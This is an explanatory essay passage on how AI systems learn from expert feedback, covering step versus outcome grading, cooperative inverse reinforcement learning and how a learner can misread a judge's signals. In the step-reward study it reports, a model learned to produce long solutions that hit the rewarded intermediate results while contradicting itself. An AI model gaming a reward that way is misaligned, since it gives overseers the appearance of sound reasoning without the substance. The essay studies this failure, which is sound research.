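An expert can mark each step of an attempt right or wrong instead of grading the whole attempt. Researchers call this process supervision, as opposed to outcome supervision, which grades only the final result. Step grades could distinguish between different explanations for the same verdict, even in ordinary cases. If a trainee's draft reverses a conviction because the defendant is likeable, the judge can approve the verdict but reject the reason.

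Most of the evidence comes from mathematics. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes an experiment by Lightman and colleagues in which people checked every step of a language model's solutions. A program trained on their marks to pick out correct solutions improved performance by about 8% compared with one trained on final answers.

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small language model on school arithmetic. They rewarded it for intermediate results that matched a worked solution, for the right final answer, or for a mixture of both.

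| Training reward | Correct answers | Logically valid reasoning (45 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 56% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |

Rewarding steps alone produced the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning. The model had learned to write long solutions that contained the right intermediate results but often contradicted themselves. In their summary, Palandye and colleagues credit step rewards with improving the reasoning, but their figures show this only for the mixture.

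Final answers may be enough when only good reasoning can reach them. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, if the data cover the task well enough, learning from final results needs more data than learning from step grades by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. That factor can still be large. If it grew with the square of the number of steps, it would be 2,500 for a 50-step task. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that training a model to predict whether an answer is right can teach it to check the steps if they largely determine the answer, but may not if the connection is loose.

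In appeals, a correct verdict is weak evidence of good reasoning, because there are only two verdicts and bad reasoning often reaches the right one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in a similar task, where language models choose the better of two responses and explain why. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanation was flawed in 26% of the cases where its choice was correct, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 34%. This combination was rare in mathematics for every model tested.

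They then rewarded a model for making the same main criticisms as a human reviewer, but only when its choice was also correct. The model averaged 63.4% accuracy across seven sets of test questions, compared with 61.6% for a model rewarded only for correct choices. (They report an average of 64.8% for the first model, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) Rewarding matching criticisms even when the choice was wrong reduced the gain. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that learned step scores can reward fluent but incorrect reasoning, and uses the final answer to constrain those scores.

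Criminal sentencing is closer to a judge's work. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict Chinese prison sentences. Part of its reward depended on how well it identified the relevant factors, such as a confession or the victim's forgiveness. The model did better with that part of the reward than without it at all five checkpoints compared. At the last one, it chose the correct sentence range in 38.4% of cases with it and 36.2% without it.

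Another language model gave those grades, and the researchers checked it against three legal experts. The experts' grades correlated at only 0.64 with each other, and the model's grades correlated at 0.59 with the experts' combined grades. So the model was nearly as good a grader as an expert, but the experts did not agree very closely on what counts as a good step.

Step grading can also fail completely. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the many kinds of step reward tried on logic and algebra problems helped. Another problem is that a judge will probably approve the steps she is prepared to defend. If sympathy affects her verdicts without her knowing it, she will mark an appeal to sympathy as wrong, and the learner will pick up her stated reasons but miss the effect of sympathy.

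### An expert who knows she is teaching

So far the expert has answered questions that someone else chose. If she knows that a system is learning from her, she can also choose informative actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches her. Both therefore benefit when she teaches the robot.

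In their example, the person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92.

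If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1. But a robot that expects her to teach will infer that she values the two about equally, and will make 50 of each, worth 50. The total is 51, so she gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains about 4 overall. Making one of each is better when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 × 51/92 = 51, the same as the mixed plan.

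Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same advantage in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most valuable place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstrator also visited other good places, and the robot did better afterwards. Similarly, a judge could teach more by deciding one mock conflict case than ten typical appeals.

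But the robot has to know how she teaches. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example in which a robot has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching uses the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teacher always uses the grass to show that it's allowed. Suppose the two possibilities start out equally likely and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes she isn't teaching concludes that there is a one-in-three chance that grass is allowed. A robot that assumes she is teaching becomes certain that grass is forbidden, and it will be wrong if grass is allowed and she just happened to take the pavement.

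Milli and Dragan proved that one mistake is never worse than the other. A robot that takes a teacher's actions literally does at least as well as a robot that looks for lessons in the actions of someone who isn't teaching. Let U be the shared payoff. The proof has three steps:

1. U(teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(non-teacher, literal robot), because a teacher adapts her actions to help the literal robot.
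2. U(non-teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(non-teacher, lesson-seeking robot), because the literal robot's model of a non-teacher is correct.
3. Together these give U(teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(non-teacher, lesson-seeking robot).

They also used records of 60 people moving around a grid with safe and dangerous colours. Some of these people knew that a learner would see their route. The literal robot inferred the dangerous colours slightly better even from people trying to teach, though chance could explain that difference. Only 70% of the would-be teachers fitted the model of teaching better than the model of ordinary play. A mixture of the two models predicted people's routes much better, but giving it to the robot did not improve the robot's inferences.

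### One account of all these signals

Jeon and colleagues treat most kinds of feedback as a choice. The learner specifies the set of options C that the expert had, and a rule ψ that translates each option into conduct whose reward it can evaluate. The probability that she chooses option c is then

P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The table applies this to a judge and adds a way in which the learner could misread each signal.

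| Signal | Options she had | What the learner takes her to prefer | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every way she could have run the hearing | The hearing she ran to all the others | Some of the others were impossible for her |
| Comparison | The two attempts shown | The chosen attempt to the other | She noticed a difference the learner did not record |
| Stopping a system during a mock hearing | Stopping it or letting it continue | The hearing cut short to the hearing as it would have gone on | She expected it to do something else |
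| Instruction or stated reason | Everything she could have said | Conduct that fits her words to conduct that fits other words | A rule stopped her from saying more |
| Praise or criticism | Praise or criticism | If she praises it, the attempt to the one she expected | The learner does not know what she expected |

In this account, the signals differ mainly in how many options they rule out and how sure the learner can be of what those options were. A demonstration is informative because the expert chose it over a huge number of alternatives, but the learner has to guess what they were. In a comparison, the expert rejects only one alternative, which the learner can see. For example, if a learner wrongly guessed that the Chinese judges who seldom mentioned precedent were free to cite it, the learner would conclude that precedent hardly mattered to them.

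The common formula also lets a learner combine signals. If the answers are independent once the reward is given, the learner multiplies their probabilities, so ten verdicts, three comparisons and an instruction can all contribute to the same estimate. Jeon and colleagues' list does not include numerical scores. Burchfiel and colleagues treat scores as measurements with errors, which requires a different model of the expert but no guess about her options.

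### What the answers cost

Asking experts takes time. The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment had nearly an hour for one appeal, and at that pace the 20 test decisions would take more than two working days. Grading steps takes even longer because someone has to evaluate every step of every attempt, as *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the program consider the expert's time when it chooses its next question.

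Researchers can also train a model to supply some of the answers. Wang and colleagues did this with human criticisms, and on similar material the result was about as good as when people criticised everything. However, the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic step labels can still be less reliable than human ones.

Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people praise or criticise a robot according to how well it did compared with their expectations. A judge might therefore praise a system that usually blunders for conducting a mediocre hearing, and criticise a better system for conducting the same hearing. A learner that took her feedback at face value would wrongly infer that her standards had changed.

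Comparisons could have a similar effect. A judge who sees only a remorseful defendant may let sympathy influence her. If she sees his appeal next to one that is identical except that the defendant is unrepentant, she may insist on treating them alike. Both decisions are sincere, but they support different accounts of what she values.

This matters most for the judge who made exceptions for 20 defendants under 21. A researcher could show her each of those cases beside an identical one with an older defendant and ask whether she stands by the difference. The exceptions look like mercy if she does and lapses if she doesn't. But that conclusion assumes she knows her own values better when she compares cases than when she has one young defendant in front of her. The comparison could instead make her fall back on the official rule and forget why she was lenient. Asking more questions wouldn't settle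 this, because her answers would be more conduct to interpret, and conduct alone cannot separate values from errors. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system with a wrong model of the person could end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.
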